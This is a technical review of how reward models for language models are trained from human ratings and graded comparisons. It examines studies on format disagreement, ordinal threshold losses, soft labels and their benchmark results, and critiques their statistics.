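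Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) replaced the benchmark with a harder one, *RewardBench 2*, built on new human prompts. They found that models score about 20 points lower on it, and that its scores correlate highly with performance in later use. Except in a subset on ties, each case compares one preferred response with three rejected ones, as *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) describes. The two extra rejected responses alone could account for much of the drop. A model that wins 93 per cent of single comparisons would beat all three rejected responses about 80 per cent of the time if its errors were independent, although errors on the same prompt probably tend to occur together.

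NVIDIA's follow-up dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), contains human preferences across a wider range of tasks and languages. A new dataset or benchmark doesn't settle which format makes the better reward model, because the reward models on a public ranking also differ in size, base model and training data. The matched data from 2024 remain more informative on that question, despite their small differences and outdated benchmark.

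### Different people in each format

NVIDIA's annotators could make their comparisons fit the ratings they had just given. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) removed that possibility by using separate groups for ratings and comparisons. Alpaca-7B, a small language model, wrote responses to varied instructions, and 26 crowdworkers judged the responses in 500 pairs. Thirteen workers rated single responses from 1 to 7. The other thirteen saw both responses in a pair and chose the better one or called them equal, without grading the difference. Four workers judged each item, and Bansal and colleagues combined the verdicts of three.

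To compare the formats, they used the ratings to rank the responses in each pair. A response rated 5 beats one rated 4, and two responses rated 5 tie. The table gives the percentage of pairs with each combination of results from the two formats.

| | Compared as equal | First preferred | Second preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ratings | 13.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 |
| First rated higher | 8.2 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
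| Second rated higher | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.2 |

The two formats give the same result in 40.6 per cent of pairs (the sum of the diagonal), so Bansal and colleagues report an inconsistency of 59.4 per cent. They also asked GPT-3.5-Turbo, a language model, to judge some 42,000 pairs in both formats, and its judgements were inconsistent in 58 per cent of them.

Most of this inconsistency comes from the 45 per cent of pairs in which one format gives a winner and the other a tie. The formats give opposite winners in 14.2 per cent of pairs (7.8 + 6.4). A developer who drops ties before training, as is usual with the Bradley-Terry loss, would be left with conflicting labels in about a third of the pairs for which both formats give a winner. This is a much smaller problem than the headline figure suggests, but still a serious one.

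It is also unclear how much of the mismatch comes from the format. Bansal and colleagues measured agreement between people within the comparison format, scoring one point for a match and half a point when only one side chose "equal". Under this rule, a fourth worker agreed with the combined verdict of the other three 62.7 per cent of the time. Applying the same rule to the table gives 40.6 + 45/2 = 63.1 per cent. A panel's ratings therefore matched a panel's comparisons about as well as one worker's comparisons matched those of three others. Two panels of three should agree somewhat better than a panel and a single worker, so the format may have some effect, but ordinary disagreement between raters could produce most of the 59.4 per cent mismatch.

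Bansal and colleagues also tried an intermediate format, in which annotators saw both responses and rated each from 1 to 7. They converted these paired ratings into an order and compared it with the order from the separate ratings. The two orders differed in 58 per cent of 500 comparisons. Because both formats used the same scale, Bansal and colleagues attribute the difference to what annotators attend to when they can see a second response. That may be right, but the figure lacks a baseline. A second round of separate ratings would also have failed to match the first in many pairs, because a single worker's rating differed from the combined rating of three others by 1.08 points on average, and the responses in a pair were often no further apart than that.

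### Which system wins depends on the question

The choice of format also affected an evaluation. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 Alpaca responses to each of 553 new instructions. Human judges compared the chosen responses with those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and other judges rated them.

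In comparisons, Alpaca without a reward model won 33.9 per cent of the time. Choosing outputs with the ratings-trained reward model raised this to 39.2 per cent, and choosing them with the comparison-trained one raised it to 45.1 per cent. When win rates came from human ratings instead, the gains were 5.0 and 4.3 points respectively. With 553 instructions, a win rate has a standard error of around two points, so the ratings-trained system's 0.7-point lead is too small to separate the two systems. In the human results, the comparison-trained system's lead of nearly six points in comparisons disappeared when win rates came from ratings.

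With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge and a different network as the reward model, the order did reverse. The ratings-trained system led 47.7 to 42.0 per cent under ratings, and the comparison-trained system led 47.3 to 43.9 per cent under comparisons. The pattern persisted when Bansal and colleagues converted the ratings to pairs and trained both reward models with the same loss, which rules out the loss function as the cause. But GPT-3.5-Turbo had also supplied the training data, so any bias it has in one format would help the system trained in that format. The human comparisons are better evidence, because people did not supply the training data.

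### The same experts in both formats

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) used the same raters for both formats in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*. They needed reference scores for testing AI systems that grade images. They chose 150 Chinese paintings in three categories and recruited five experts for each category. Every expert rated 50 paintings from 1 to 5 on brush technique, coloration, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. After two days' rest, the same experts judged 612 pairs of those paintings on each dimension, with ties allowed.

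The experts used the rating scale very differently, although all of them had studied reference paintings for each level and could look at these again while rating. Their mean scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of 1s and 5s ranged from 10 to 81 per cent.

Zhao and colleagues then made two rankings of the paintings for each expert, one from the expert's ratings and one from the expert's comparisons, and correlated each with the whole panel's ranking. A correlation of 1 means the same order. The correlations ranged from 0.714 to 0.870 for ratings and from 0.777 to 0.923 for comparisons, so the ranges overlap a good deal. The average correlation between pairs of experts was also higher for comparisons, at 0.739 against 0.621 for ratings.

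Some of this advantage comes from the amount of data. Each expert compared each painting about 24 times on each dimension but rated it only once, and averaging many judgements reduces noise. Zhao and colleagues therefore also converted each expert's ratings into verdicts on the same 612 pairs. Agreement, measured with a kappa-like coefficient for several raters, was then 0.373 for comparisons and 0.306 for ratings. Comparisons had higher agreement in 12 of the 15 combinations of category and dimension. The experts rated the paintings first, and that familiarity may have helped them agree in the comparisons.

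The comparisons took 108 hours of expert time and the ratings took 7. A single expert's comparisons, which took about seven hours, correlated at 0.860 with the panel's full ranking from comparisons. Three experts' ratings, which took under an hour and a half together, correlated at 0.910 with the panel's ranking from ratings. The overlap between the three experts and the five-person panel favors the second correlation. Still, a developer with a fixed budget might get a better ranking from more raters than from more comparisons.

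### How the two sets of judgements are fused

Comparisons give an order but no fixed scale, so Zhao and colleagues use a few ratings to set the scale. For each category and dimension, they pick up to two paintings at each of levels 2, 3 and 4 as anchors, choosing those on which the experts' ratings differed least.

They then score all the paintings with Elo, the rating method from chess. Every painting starts at 1500. For each comparison, the method computes the result it expects from the two current scores and corrects both by a fraction of the error:

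q(i) ← q(i) + K × (result − expected result).

The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. With K = 32, a painting that beats an equally scored rival gains 16 points and the rival loses 16. Pairs with an anchor use a smaller K of 6. After each pass through the comparisons, every anchor moves 15 per cent of the way back to a target score that reflects its level. After 150 passes, a final step turns the Elo score q into a grade between 1 and 5:

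grade = 1 + 4 × σ(aq + b),

where a and b are the values that best fit the anchors.

As a check, Zhao and colleagues replaced Elo with a Bradley-Terry model that allows for ties. The two sets of grades differed by 0.157 on average and had almost the same order, so the choice of ranking method matters little once the anchors are in place. The agreement is weaker evidence that the distances are right, because both methods share the anchors and the final step. The target scores for levels 2, 3 and 4 are 400 Elo points apart, so the fusion brings back the assumption that the levels are equally spaced.

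NVIDIA also trains its combined reward model on ratings first and comparisons second, but without anchors. Once the Bradley-Terry training begins, the scores drift far outside the range from 0 to 4 because nothing constrains them to it. This doesn't interfere with ranking responses to the same prompt, but it makes the scores less useful for judging whether a response is good enough.

### Why the formats disagree

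Coarse rating levels can explain many of the mismatches that involve a tie. In the crowdworker study, about 80 per cent of ratings were above 4 on the seven-point scale, so most responses shared the top three levels. That alone would produce frequent ties between responses that people can tell apart. Two nearly equal responses can also fall on opposite sides of a threshold, so their ratings differ even though the comparison is a tie. Coarseness cannot explain cases where the two formats pick opposite winners, because a rater with fixed thresholds and no noise never gives the better response the lower grade.

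Differences in how raters use the scale can explain some of those cases. If a strict rater gives the better response a 4 and a lenient rater gives the worse one a 5, the worse response ranks higher. This could happen in Bansal and colleagues' study, where different workers could rate the two responses, although combining three ratings makes it less likely. Strictness cannot explain why the art experts agreed less in their ratings, because Zhao and colleagues ranked the paintings separately for each expert, and adding a point to all of an expert's scores does not change the ranking. Frequent use of the ends of the scale could still matter, because an expert who gives a 1 or a 5 in 81 per cent of cases sorts most of the paintings into two groups and can express few distinctions within them.

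The third explanation, that people attend to different qualities in each format, rests mainly on what raters wrote. Bansal and colleagues collected reasons for the judgements on 50 instructions. One instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words in which two people's names each appear once. Both responses failed to follow it. In the comparison, two of three annotators preferred the longer response, and one of them called the shorter one "kind of boring". The people who rated each response on its own checked it against the instruction, and gave the longer one a 2 and the shorter one a 4. When both responses break the rules, people seem to compare them on their remaining differences, but take the broken rules into account when rating each one separately.

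Examples like this are persuasive about single cases but do not establish a general rule. In their abstract, Bansal and colleagues describe the opposite tendency, with people favouring dense answers when they rate and accurate ones when they compare. The art study offers some indirect support. Agreement differed most between the formats for overall quality, which requires experts to weigh several qualities, and least for coloration. However, vaguer criteria could produce the same pattern without any shift in attention.

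Noise can produce mismatches even when the format stays the same. When Zhao and colleagues showed experts the same pair twice, they gave the same verdict in 78 to 93 per cent of cases. Crowdworkers judging similar responses from one small language model are unlikely to be more consistent than specialists judging paintings in their own field. Noise and coarse levels together could therefore produce most of the mismatches in the crowdworker study, and scale use and attention could add an uncertain share of the reversals.

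Each explanation calls for a different treatment. A threshold model can account for coarse rating levels and noise, and treat ratings and comparisons as two measurements of a single score. Adding a term for each rater can correct for differences in strictness. If people judge by different qualities in the two formats, no single score will fit both, and the developer has to choose the format that suits the intended use. Comparisons suit picking among several responses to one prompt, and ratings suit deciding whether a response is good enough to show to a user.

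## Learning the thresholds from graded comparisons

Afsharrad and colleagues estimate from the grades how large a difference in reward separates "slightly better" from "better", rather than setting margins, weights or target probabilities by hand. They take the threshold model for single ratings, replace the score with the difference between two rewards, and learn the thresholds and rewards together.

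They call this the first principled framework for using such grades to train reward models, but statisticians had the underlying model much earlier. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, credits the version for graded comparisons to Agresti in 1992, and a three-level version with a tie in the middle to Rao and Kupper in 1967. Researchers have used such models for taste tests with five response levels, where each drink had a single score and took part in many comparisons. A reward model instead has to compute the score from the text of a response that annotators may have compared only once.

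### From a reward difference to seven probabilities

Write d for r(first) − r(second), the lead of the first response over the second. The grades run from −3 to 3, and in this section a positive grade favours the first response. In the model, an annotator's impression equals d plus logistic noise, and six thresholds cut the range of impressions into seven intervals. For a grade whose interval runs from a to b,

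P(grade) = σ(b − d) − σ(a − d).

For the top grade the first term is 1, and for the bottom grade the second term is 0. The table uses thresholds at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3, and a true difference of 1.

| Grade | Interval | Probability at d = 1 | Difference with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | below −3 | 0.02 | none |
| −2 | −3 to −1.5 | 0.06 | −2.25 |
| −1 | −1.5 to −0.5 | 0.11 | −1 |
| 0 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.20 | 0 |
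| +1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.24 | 1 |
| +2 | 1.5 to 3 | 0.26 | 2.25 |
| +3 | above 3 | 0.12 | none |

The loss on a comparison is −log P(observed grade). As d grows, the loss falls at the rate

σ(a − d) + σ(b − d) − 1.

This rate is zero when d is halfway between a and b, which gives the values in the last column. A "slightly better" rating therefore pulls two rewards together if they are more than 1 apart, which Meta's margin loss never does. The two losses coincide only for the top grade.

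The difference matters when annotators disagree. Suppose again that three annotators call the first response "slightly better" and two give the second response the top grade. With the large margins, the first response led by 0.40. With the ordered logit and the thresholds above, the second leads by 0.51. The two strong preferences affect the result about as much as before, but the three weak ones affect it less, because "slightly better" is also evidence that the gap is small. Other thresholds could give a different result, so the balance between strong and weak preferences now depends partly on what the model learns from the rest of the data.

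### The all-threshold loss

Afsharrad and colleagues also test a second loss, which treats each threshold as a separate yes-or-no question. For a grade of +1, d should lie above the four lowest thresholds and below the two highest. For each threshold, the loss adds a Bradley-Terry term, −log σ(distance), where the distance from d to the threshold is positive if d is on the correct side and negative if on the wrong side.

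The all-threshold loss penalises large misses more heavily than the ordered logit does. If d is 1 and the annotator's grade is +1, the ordered logit loss is 1.41 and the all-threshold loss is 1.37. If the grade is −3, the ordered logit loss is 4.02 and the all-threshold loss is 9.87, because d is on the wrong side of four thresholds.

Adding up the slopes of the six terms gives a simple result. As d grows, the all-threshold loss falls at a rate equal to

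observed grade − expected grade,

where the expected grade is the average that the ordered logit predicts from the same thresholds, using the codes −3 to 3. The equally spaced codes have therefore returned. An annotator whose grade is four levels above the expected one pushes the rewards apart four times as hard as an annotator whose grade is one level above it. In the ordered logit, no single grade can push with a strength of more than 1. For the five annotators above, the all-threshold loss gives the second response a lead of 0.71.

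The printed formula for this loss seems to contain an error. Afsharrad and colleagues number the levels from −3 to 3 and the thresholds −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3, leaving out 0. Their formula places d above every threshold whose number is lower than the grade and below all the others. This correctly gives the interval between thresholds −1 and 1 for grade 0, but it gives the same interval for grade +1. It also puts grade +3 between thresholds 2 and 3, so no grade occupies the region above threshold 3.

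The rule works when levels and thresholds are both numbered consecutively from 1, as in *On the Consistency of Ordinal Regression Methods* (2014). It fails for the positive grades when the numbering skips 0. A corrected version would also place d above the threshold with the same number as a positive grade. The paper's formula for the ordered logit has the right intervals, so the error may be only in the notation. But if the training code follows the printed rule, the model would learn from "slightly better" only when the second response was the better one, and the all-threshold results would understate what the method can do.

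### Symmetric thresholds

The thresholds in the example mirror each other around zero. This follows from assuming that swapping the two responses only changes the sign of the grade. The chance of a grade of k or higher at difference d must then equal the chance of −k or lower at difference −d. If t(k) is the threshold at the inner edge of grade k, the first chance is σ(d − t(k)) and the second is σ(d + t(−k)). These are equal for every d only if t(−k) = −t(k). The proof in the paper's appendix numbers the thresholds differently from the main text, but its conclusion is correct.

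Afsharrad and colleagues also train an asymmetric version, with all six thresholds free. They motivate it with biases such as loss aversion, and suggest that annotators may endorse a response more cautiously than they criticise one. Such a difference cannot make the thresholds asymmetric if the order of the responses is arbitrary, because an annotator who chooses either "the first is much better" or "the second is much better" endorses one response and criticises the other. Free thresholds can instead capture an effect of the order in which the responses appear.

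HelpSteer2 may contain a small effect of this kind. Wang and colleagues report that annotators preferred the second response in 41.6 per cent of pairs and the first in 36.5 per cent. Annotators may favour what they read last, or stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Free thresholds could absorb a preference for the second response by all shifting in the same direction. *Remarks on Loss Function of Threshold Method for Ordinal Regression Problem* (2024) notes that, in ordinary threshold models, adding the same constant to the score and to every threshold leaves the loss unchanged, so such a shift has no meaning. It is meaningful for comparisons because the score is a difference in rewards, which must be zero when a response is compared with itself, and this fixes the origin.

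Training also has to keep the thresholds in order. Gradient descent could otherwise move the threshold for "better" below the one for "slightly better" and produce a negative probability. Afsharrad and colleagues avoid this by learning the logarithms of the gaps:

t(1) = e^(α(1)), t(2) = t(1) + e^(α(2)), t(3) = t(2) + e^(α(3)).

Because e^α is always positive, the thresholds stay in order however the optimiser changes the three α values. Thresholds of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 correspond to α values of about −0.69, 0 and 0.41. The negative thresholds are the same values with the sign reversed, so the symmetric version adds only three parameters to the network.

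### Why the scale needs a penalty

If a model can place every training comparison inside the correct interval, it can always lower its loss by scaling up all rewards and thresholds by the same factor. For example, a pair with grade +1 and a reward difference of 1 lies in the middle of the interval from 0.5 to 1.5, and the model gives that grade a probability of 0.24. Doubling all rewards and thresholds raises the probability to 0.46, and multiplying them by ten instead raises it to 0.99. Because the spread of the noise stays fixed, the scaling amounts to assuming that annotators are more consistent.

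Contradictory grades would normally stop this growth, because a larger scale increases the loss on misplaced comparisons. But a network with billions of parameters can come close to memorising its training pairs, and each pair in HelpSteer2 has only one combined grade. The older models have a similar problem. Cattelan notes that a player who wins every match gets an infinite score in a Bradley-Terry model, and that statisticians add a penalty to keep the estimate finite.

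Afsharrad and colleagues add λ times the sum of the squared thresholds to the loss. With λ = 0, both thresholds and rewards grew throughout training. With λ = 0.1 or 1, they settled, and the rewards of preferred responses in the evaluation data ended up between about 0 and 2. The penalty limits the rewards only indirectly. The rewards in a pair with the top grade can still move apart, since the pair's loss keeps falling as d increases. The paper's claim that the penalty ensures a finite solution is therefore too strong.

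Learning the thresholds still requires setting λ, the weight of the penalty, by hand. The best λ was between 0.1 and 5 and depended on the language model and dataset. Because the penalty squares the thresholds, it pulls hardest on the outermost ones, so λ can affect their spacing as well as their overall scale. With λ = 0.1, the thresholds jumped suddenly between stable phases. The rewards were unreliable during the jumps, and Afsharrad and colleagues did not evaluate model versions saved at those times.

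### Results on two benchmarks

The experiments used three language models with seven or eight billion parameters (Llama, Mistral and Zephyr) and two datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. Afsharrad and colleagues trained each combination with three hand-set losses and three threshold methods, then tested the reward models on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, a harder benchmark covering chat, safety, maths and code. That makes 12 settings in which to compare the six methods. Averaging the overall scores across the six combinations of model and dataset gives these results in per cent:

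| Method | RM-Bench | RewardBench | Settings with the best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered logit, symmetric | 63.8 | 78.5 | 7 |
| Scaled loss | 62.0 | 76.8 | 2 |
| Margin | 62.8 | 75.4 | 1 |
| All-threshold | 60.7 | 75.3 | 1 |
| Ordered logit, asymmetric | 60.1 | 75.1 | 0 |
| Soft label | 59.9 | 73.8 | 1 |

The symmetric version has the highest average on both benchmarks. It matches or exceeds every hand-set loss in seven of 12 settings, although Afsharrad and colleagues describe their methods as doing so consistently. Its largest lead over the best hand-set loss is 4.1 points, for Llama trained on HelpSteer2, and its largest deficit is 3.9 points, for Zephyr trained on the same data, both on RewardBench. The other two threshold methods have lower averages than the margin and the scaled loss, so learning the thresholds does not by itself improve results.

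The 12 settings also provide less evidence than 12 independent tests would, because they are six sets of trained models, each tested on two benchmarks. The symmetric version won on both benchmarks for two of the six. Every run used a single random seed, and the paper's noise experiments indicate how much scores can vary for no obvious reason. When Afsharrad and colleagues moved 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of the training labels by one level, the RewardBench scores were 82.8, 82.9, 80.8 and 84.6, so the most heavily altered labels produced the highest score. Variation of this size could reverse the order of methods in most of the settings.

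The benchmarks also have limits. *HelpSteer3-Preference* describes RewardBench as saturated and lists artefacts in its questions, such as correct maths answers being formatted differently from incorrect ones. RM-Bench was meant to be harder, and parts of it may be too hard for models of this size. Nearly all of them scored between 48 and 60 per cent on maths and code, where guessing would give about 50. Much of the difference in overall scores therefore comes from the safety questions, on which results for HelpSteer3 and Zephyr ranged from 51 to 73 per cent. NVIDIA's best reward model trained on HelpSteer3, which started from a 70-billion-parameter language model, reached 82.4 per cent on RM-Bench. No choice of loss made a comparable difference for the small models.

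The asymmetric version's poor results are hard to explain. Afsharrad and colleagues take the symmetric version's advantage as a sign that human preferences are symmetric. But free thresholds can also become symmetric during training, and three extra parameters are unlikely to cause much overfitting in a network of this size. Differences in optimisation or between individual runs seem a more likely cause. Training with free thresholds and checking whether they end up symmetric would test the symmetry claim directly.

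### Predicting the grade

A threshold model predicts how strong a preference is as well as its direction. Afsharrad and colleagues' headline figure, that about 85 per cent of held-out predictions fall within one level of the annotators' grade, comes from the HelpSteer3 validation data. On that data, the symmetric version with Llama predicted the exact grade about 55 per cent of the time. On the HelpSteer2 test set, the same method was within one level for 72.5 per cent of comparisons and exactly right for 29.7 per cent. HelpSteer3 has more than four times as many comparisons, which probably accounts for part of the gap. On the HelpSteer2 training data, the model was exactly right 60.2 per cent of the time, about twice as often as on the test set, so it had memorised a good deal.

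They also tested whether a developer could train a reward model with a hand-set loss and add thresholds afterwards. They froze three such models, fitted thresholds to the reward differences in the training data, and compared the resulting predictions with those of the jointly trained model. The table shows the results for the 448 test comparisons. The first row gives approximate figures for a rule that always predicts 0, calculated from the grade distribution that Wang and colleagues report for the whole dataset.

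| Method | Mean error in levels | Exact (%) | Within one level (%) | Within two levels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 1.40 | 22 | 55 | 83 |
| Scaled loss, thresholds added afterwards | 2.667 | 10.9 | 37.1 | 44.0 |
| Margin, thresholds added afterwards | 2.181 | 16.1 | 48.7 | 59.6 |
| Soft label, thresholds added afterwards | 1.725 | 12.9 | 47.8 | 78.1 |
| Symmetric ordered logit, trained jointly | 1.060 | 29.7 | 72.5 | 92.9 |

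Joint training reduced the mean error by 38 per cent relative to the best of the three fitted models, and Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that joint training is essential. But always predicting 0 beats all three fitted models on every measure. The fitted models could have matched that baseline with thresholds far enough apart to put every comparison in the middle level, so the fitting procedure must have failed to find good thresholds for new data. The soft-label model had a mean error of 1.609 even on the training comparisons used to fit its thresholds.

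One possible reason is that the procedure adjusted only the thresholds and not the scale of the frozen rewards. The model assumes noise of a fixed size, so if the rewards are too spread out or too close together for that noise, the thresholds with the highest likelihood can predict grades badly. Fitting one multiplier for the rewards, on data that the reward model had not seen, would have made the comparison fairer. Joint training reduces the mean error by about a quarter compared with the constant guess, but it is unclear how much of that improvement a better fit after training could achieve.

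The middle level, 0, also means something different in these data than in the model. In the ordered logit, an annotator gives a 0 when two responses seem about equally good. NVIDIA's annotators could not choose 0, so the 0s in HelpSteer2 come from averaging ratings that disagreed. NVIDIA discarded these pairs before training its own reward models, but this experiment includes them, since its 8,677 training and 448 test comparisons add up to the full 9,125.

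The other grades are also rounded averages, so they already depend on equally spaced codes. The learned thresholds therefore reflect annotators' habits combined with NVIDIA's filter and rounding rule. They are less informative than the paper suggests about how a person decides between "slightly better" and "better".

### How large the errors are

Afsharrad and colleagues also measured how strongly reward models favour the worse response when they choose wrongly. They compared the symmetric ordered logit with a model trained on the basic Bradley-Terry loss, which does not appear in the main results, using Llama and HelpSteer2 for both. On RewardBench, the Bradley-Terry model made 433 errors and the ordered logit made 282. In these errors, the Bradley-Terry model scored the worse response 3.827 points higher on average, and the ordered logit scored it 0.501 points higher, a margin 87 per cent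 smaller.

The appendix calculates these margins by subtracting the rewards without normalising them. Dividing all of a model's rewards by 7.6 would leave its ranking of every pair unchanged but make the margins of its errors 7.6 times smaller, which is the whole reported difference. The two models could easily have ended up on different scales, because the penalty on the thresholds limits the size of the ordered logit's rewards, while nothing similar limits those of the Bradley-Terry model, whose errors reached margins of about 20.

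Raw margins still indicate confidence, because both models use logistic noise of the same size. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a lead of 3.8 for the worse response implies a 98 per cent chance that people prefer it, so the model was badly overconfident. But a developer could correct this by dividing all its rewards by a constant or by penalising large rewards during training. The experiment changed both the use of grades and the regularisation, so it can't show which of them reduced the errors. A comparison with a penalised Bradley-Terry model would separate the two effects.

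*ResponseRank* proposes measuring learned preference strength by correlating the sizes of the model's reward differences between pairs of items with the sizes of the true differences. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant leaves this correlation unchanged. The true values are known only in simulations, so with human judgements a developer has to use an approximation. A simpler check would be to divide each model's average error margin by its average margin on the pairs it ranks correctly.

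The number of errors does not depend on the scale, and a fall from 433 to 282 is considerable. But it comes from one pair of trained models and fits poorly with the main results. The 282 errors are 9.4 per cent of RewardBench's 2,985 pairs, while the symmetric version's average score of 84.3 per cent implies an error rate of nearly 16 per cent. The two rates need not match, because RewardBench averages four categories and gives maths questions extra weight. However, the model's error rate was below 9.4 per cent only in the chat category.

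### Noisy labels and raters who differ

Learned thresholds do protect against one rater habit. Suppose all annotators exaggerate by one level, calling slight preferences "better" and moderate ones "much better". Training can lower the thresholds for these grades to 0.5 and 1.5 without changing the rewards. Only the distinction between the two strongest grades is lost. With hand-set margins, the same exaggeration would push the rewards further apart, because each pair would get the margin of the next grade up. If annotators instead shifted every grade one level towards the second response, only the asymmetric version's thresholds could adjust for it.

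In one of their noise tests, Afsharrad and colleagues moved each chosen label up or down with equal probability. They describe this as a test of such systematic bias, but the labels had no common shift for the thresholds to absorb. They ran the test only on the symmetric version, where RewardBench scores stayed between 80.8 and 84.6 per cent, compared with 84.3 for the original labels.

This stability makes sense because moving a label by one level never turns a preference for one response into a preference for the other. A +2 becomes a +1 or a +3, and a +1 becomes a +2 or a 0. The noise removes the direction from about half of the slight preferences and gives the 0s a random direction, but it doesn't change the direction of any clear preference. Both benchmarks measure only direction, so the noise barely affects their scores.

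The second test replaced labels with random draws from all seven levels, which reverses a clear preference three times in seven. With a quarter of the labels replaced, the RewardBench score fell to 80.4 per cent, while the RM-Bench score stayed the same. The RewardBench score fell to 75.7 with half replaced and to 53.2, close to guessing, with all replaced. Random labels favour neither response, so they largely cancel out over many similar pairs, and a model can still learn a good deal despite them.

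Differences between raters need not cancel out. Suppose one group of annotators has thresholds at 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and a bolder group has thresholds half as large. At a true difference of 1, the first group gives the top grade 12 per cent of the time and the bolder group 38 per cent. A model that applied the first group's thresholds to everyone would need a difference of 2.5 to account for the bolder group's 38 per cent. The discrepancy acts mostly as extra noise if both groups judge a random mix of pairs. But if the bolder group judges code and the other judges translations, the model can overestimate the differences in quality between answers about code.

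HelpSteer3 may contain such a pattern. According to *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the combined grades cluster around −2 and 2 for the general, science and code prompts, whose annotators came from one vendor, and around 0 for the multilingual prompts, whose annotators came from another. The first vendor may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgements, or the multilingual prompts may have been easier, making the responses closer in quality. A model with one set of thresholds attributes the whole difference to response quality.

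Cattelan describes extensions of the threshold model that deal with this by letting the thresholds depend on characteristics of the judge, vary randomly from judge to judge, or differ between hidden groups inferred from the data. *ResponseRank* does not use thresholds. It ranks comparisons by strength within groups that share the same grading habits, such as all the comparisons made by one annotator, and trains the reward differences to follow that ranking. If an annotator prefers one response strongly in one pair and slightly in another, the first pair should have the larger difference, regardless of how often that annotator uses the top grade. Both approaches require a record of which annotator gave which grade, which is lost when the grades for each pair are combined into a single label.

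## Reading "slightly better" as a share of the population

Apple chose its soft labels by hand and treated them as settings to tune. Liu and colleagues use the same loss but interpret each label as a share of the population, so 0.75 means that 75 per cent of people would prefer the first response. This gives a developer a reason to choose one number over another, and the model has no thresholds to learn.

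### One assumption about the average

Let s be the share of the population that prefers the first response in a pair. Let Z be the number between 0 and 1 that stands for one annotator's grade, where 1 means that the first response is better, 0 means that the second is better and 0.5 is a tie. Liu and colleagues assume that for every pair

E[Z] = s.

Marginal unbiasedness means that the average label over annotators, each treated as a random draw from the population, equals the share of people who prefer the first response. Single labels may be far from that share as long as the errors cancel out. The idea is modeled on Francis Galton's 1907 account of a competition to guess the weight of an ox, in which 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198.

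With only two levels, reading the average label as a share of the population is the usual assumption behind Bradley-Terry training. If 80 per cent of people prefer the first response and each annotator picks a favourite, the average label is 0.8. This holds only if the annotators resemble the population, and a team of trained contractors may not. With more levels, the assumption also implies that changing the answer form leaves the average label unchanged.

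Suppose s is 0.8 and the form offers the levels 0, 0.5 and 1. The assumption holds if annotators choose 0.5 with probability 0.4 and 1 with probability 0.6, because 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.8. In general, if a and b are the levels on either side of s, the assumption holds if annotators choose b with probability (s − a)/(b − a) and a otherwise. It also holds if annotators never choose 0.5 (a tie) and instead choose 0 with probability 0.2 and 1 with probability 0.8. Liu and colleagues prove that every pattern with the right average is a mixture of such two-level patterns.

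The construction shows that the assumption is consistent for any single scale whose levels cover a wide enough range. Apple's values run from 0.05 to 0.95, so no mixture of them can average 0.99 for a pair on which 99 per cent of people agree. But even where a suitable pattern exists, that isn't evidence that annotators follow it.

### Same average loss, less noise

Write d for the first response's lead in reward. Since log σ(d) − log σ(−d) = d, the soft-label loss simplifies to

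−log σ(−d) − Z × d.

The label Z appears only once in the loss, multiplied by d, so averaging the loss over annotators replaces Z with its mean, s. A given reward model therefore has the same expected loss under every scale that satisfies the assumption. When s is 0.8, that loss is lowest at d = 1.39, where σ(d) = 0.8, whether annotators chose from two levels or five.

With limited data, the scales differ in how much the labels vary around s. If annotators use only the two nearest levels, the variance is (s − a)(b − s). For a true share of 0.8, this gives:

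| Levels | Labels and their probabilities | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 0 (0.2), 1 (0.8) | 0.16 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.5 (0.4), 1 (0.6) | 0.06 |
| 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0.75 (0.8), 1 (0.2) | 0.01 |

A developer would need 64 two-level labels, 24 three-level labels or 4 five-level labels to estimate this share with a standard error of 0.05. In a lay summary, Liu and colleagues explain the gain with the example of a tie, where an annotator who can only answer "better" or "worse" adds noise either way, and a third option removes it.

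The gain disappears if annotators use only the ends of the scale. Adding levels does not always help either. A form with the levels 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1 has no option for a tie, so at a true share of 0.5 its labels have a variance of at least 0.0625, while labels from the three-level form can have zero variance.

Noisy labels also give a model more ways to look good on its training data by luck, and Liu and colleagues prove that graded labels never leave more room for this than two-way labels do. They measure the room with Rademacher complexity. To compute it, one gives every training pair a random sign, plus or minus, multiplies the pair's loss by that sign, and finds the model with the largest average. The complexity is the mean of this maximum over many draws. Because the signs are pure noise, a high value means that the class of models is flexible enough to fit noise. A standard bound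 limits how far the loss on new data can exceed the training loss, and it becomes tighter as the complexity falls. The result is

complexity with exact shares ≤ complexity with graded labels ≤ complexity with two-way labels.

The proof uses a biased coin to turn a graded label into a binary one, so a label of 0.75 becomes 1 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise. This adds noise without changing the average, and such noise cannot lower the maximum on average. The theorem does not give the size of the gain, which could be zero, and a tighter bound on the error doesn't guarantee a smaller error.

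### Four kinds of label from one reward model

To measure the gain, Liu and colleagues used the Skywork preference dataset, which has 77,016 pairs and only two-way labels. They generated graded labels from the scores of a reward model with 27 billion parameters, which its developers had trained on the same dataset. They set the share for each pair to

s = σ((r(first) − r(second))/T), with T = 20/3,

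and drew two-, three- and five-level labels from s with the probabilities described above. The five levels were 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. A fourth set of labels used s itself. No person graded anything, so the labels satisfied the assumption by construction. The experiments can show what follows if the assumption holds, but not whether it holds for people.

In choosing T, Liu and colleagues also assumed that how strongly people prefer a response is a guide to how many people prefer it. Without T, most shares would have been close to 1. They adjusted it by hand until the distribution of shares peaked between 0.6 and 0.7, partly because many pairs in two datasets of graded ratings show only a slight preference.

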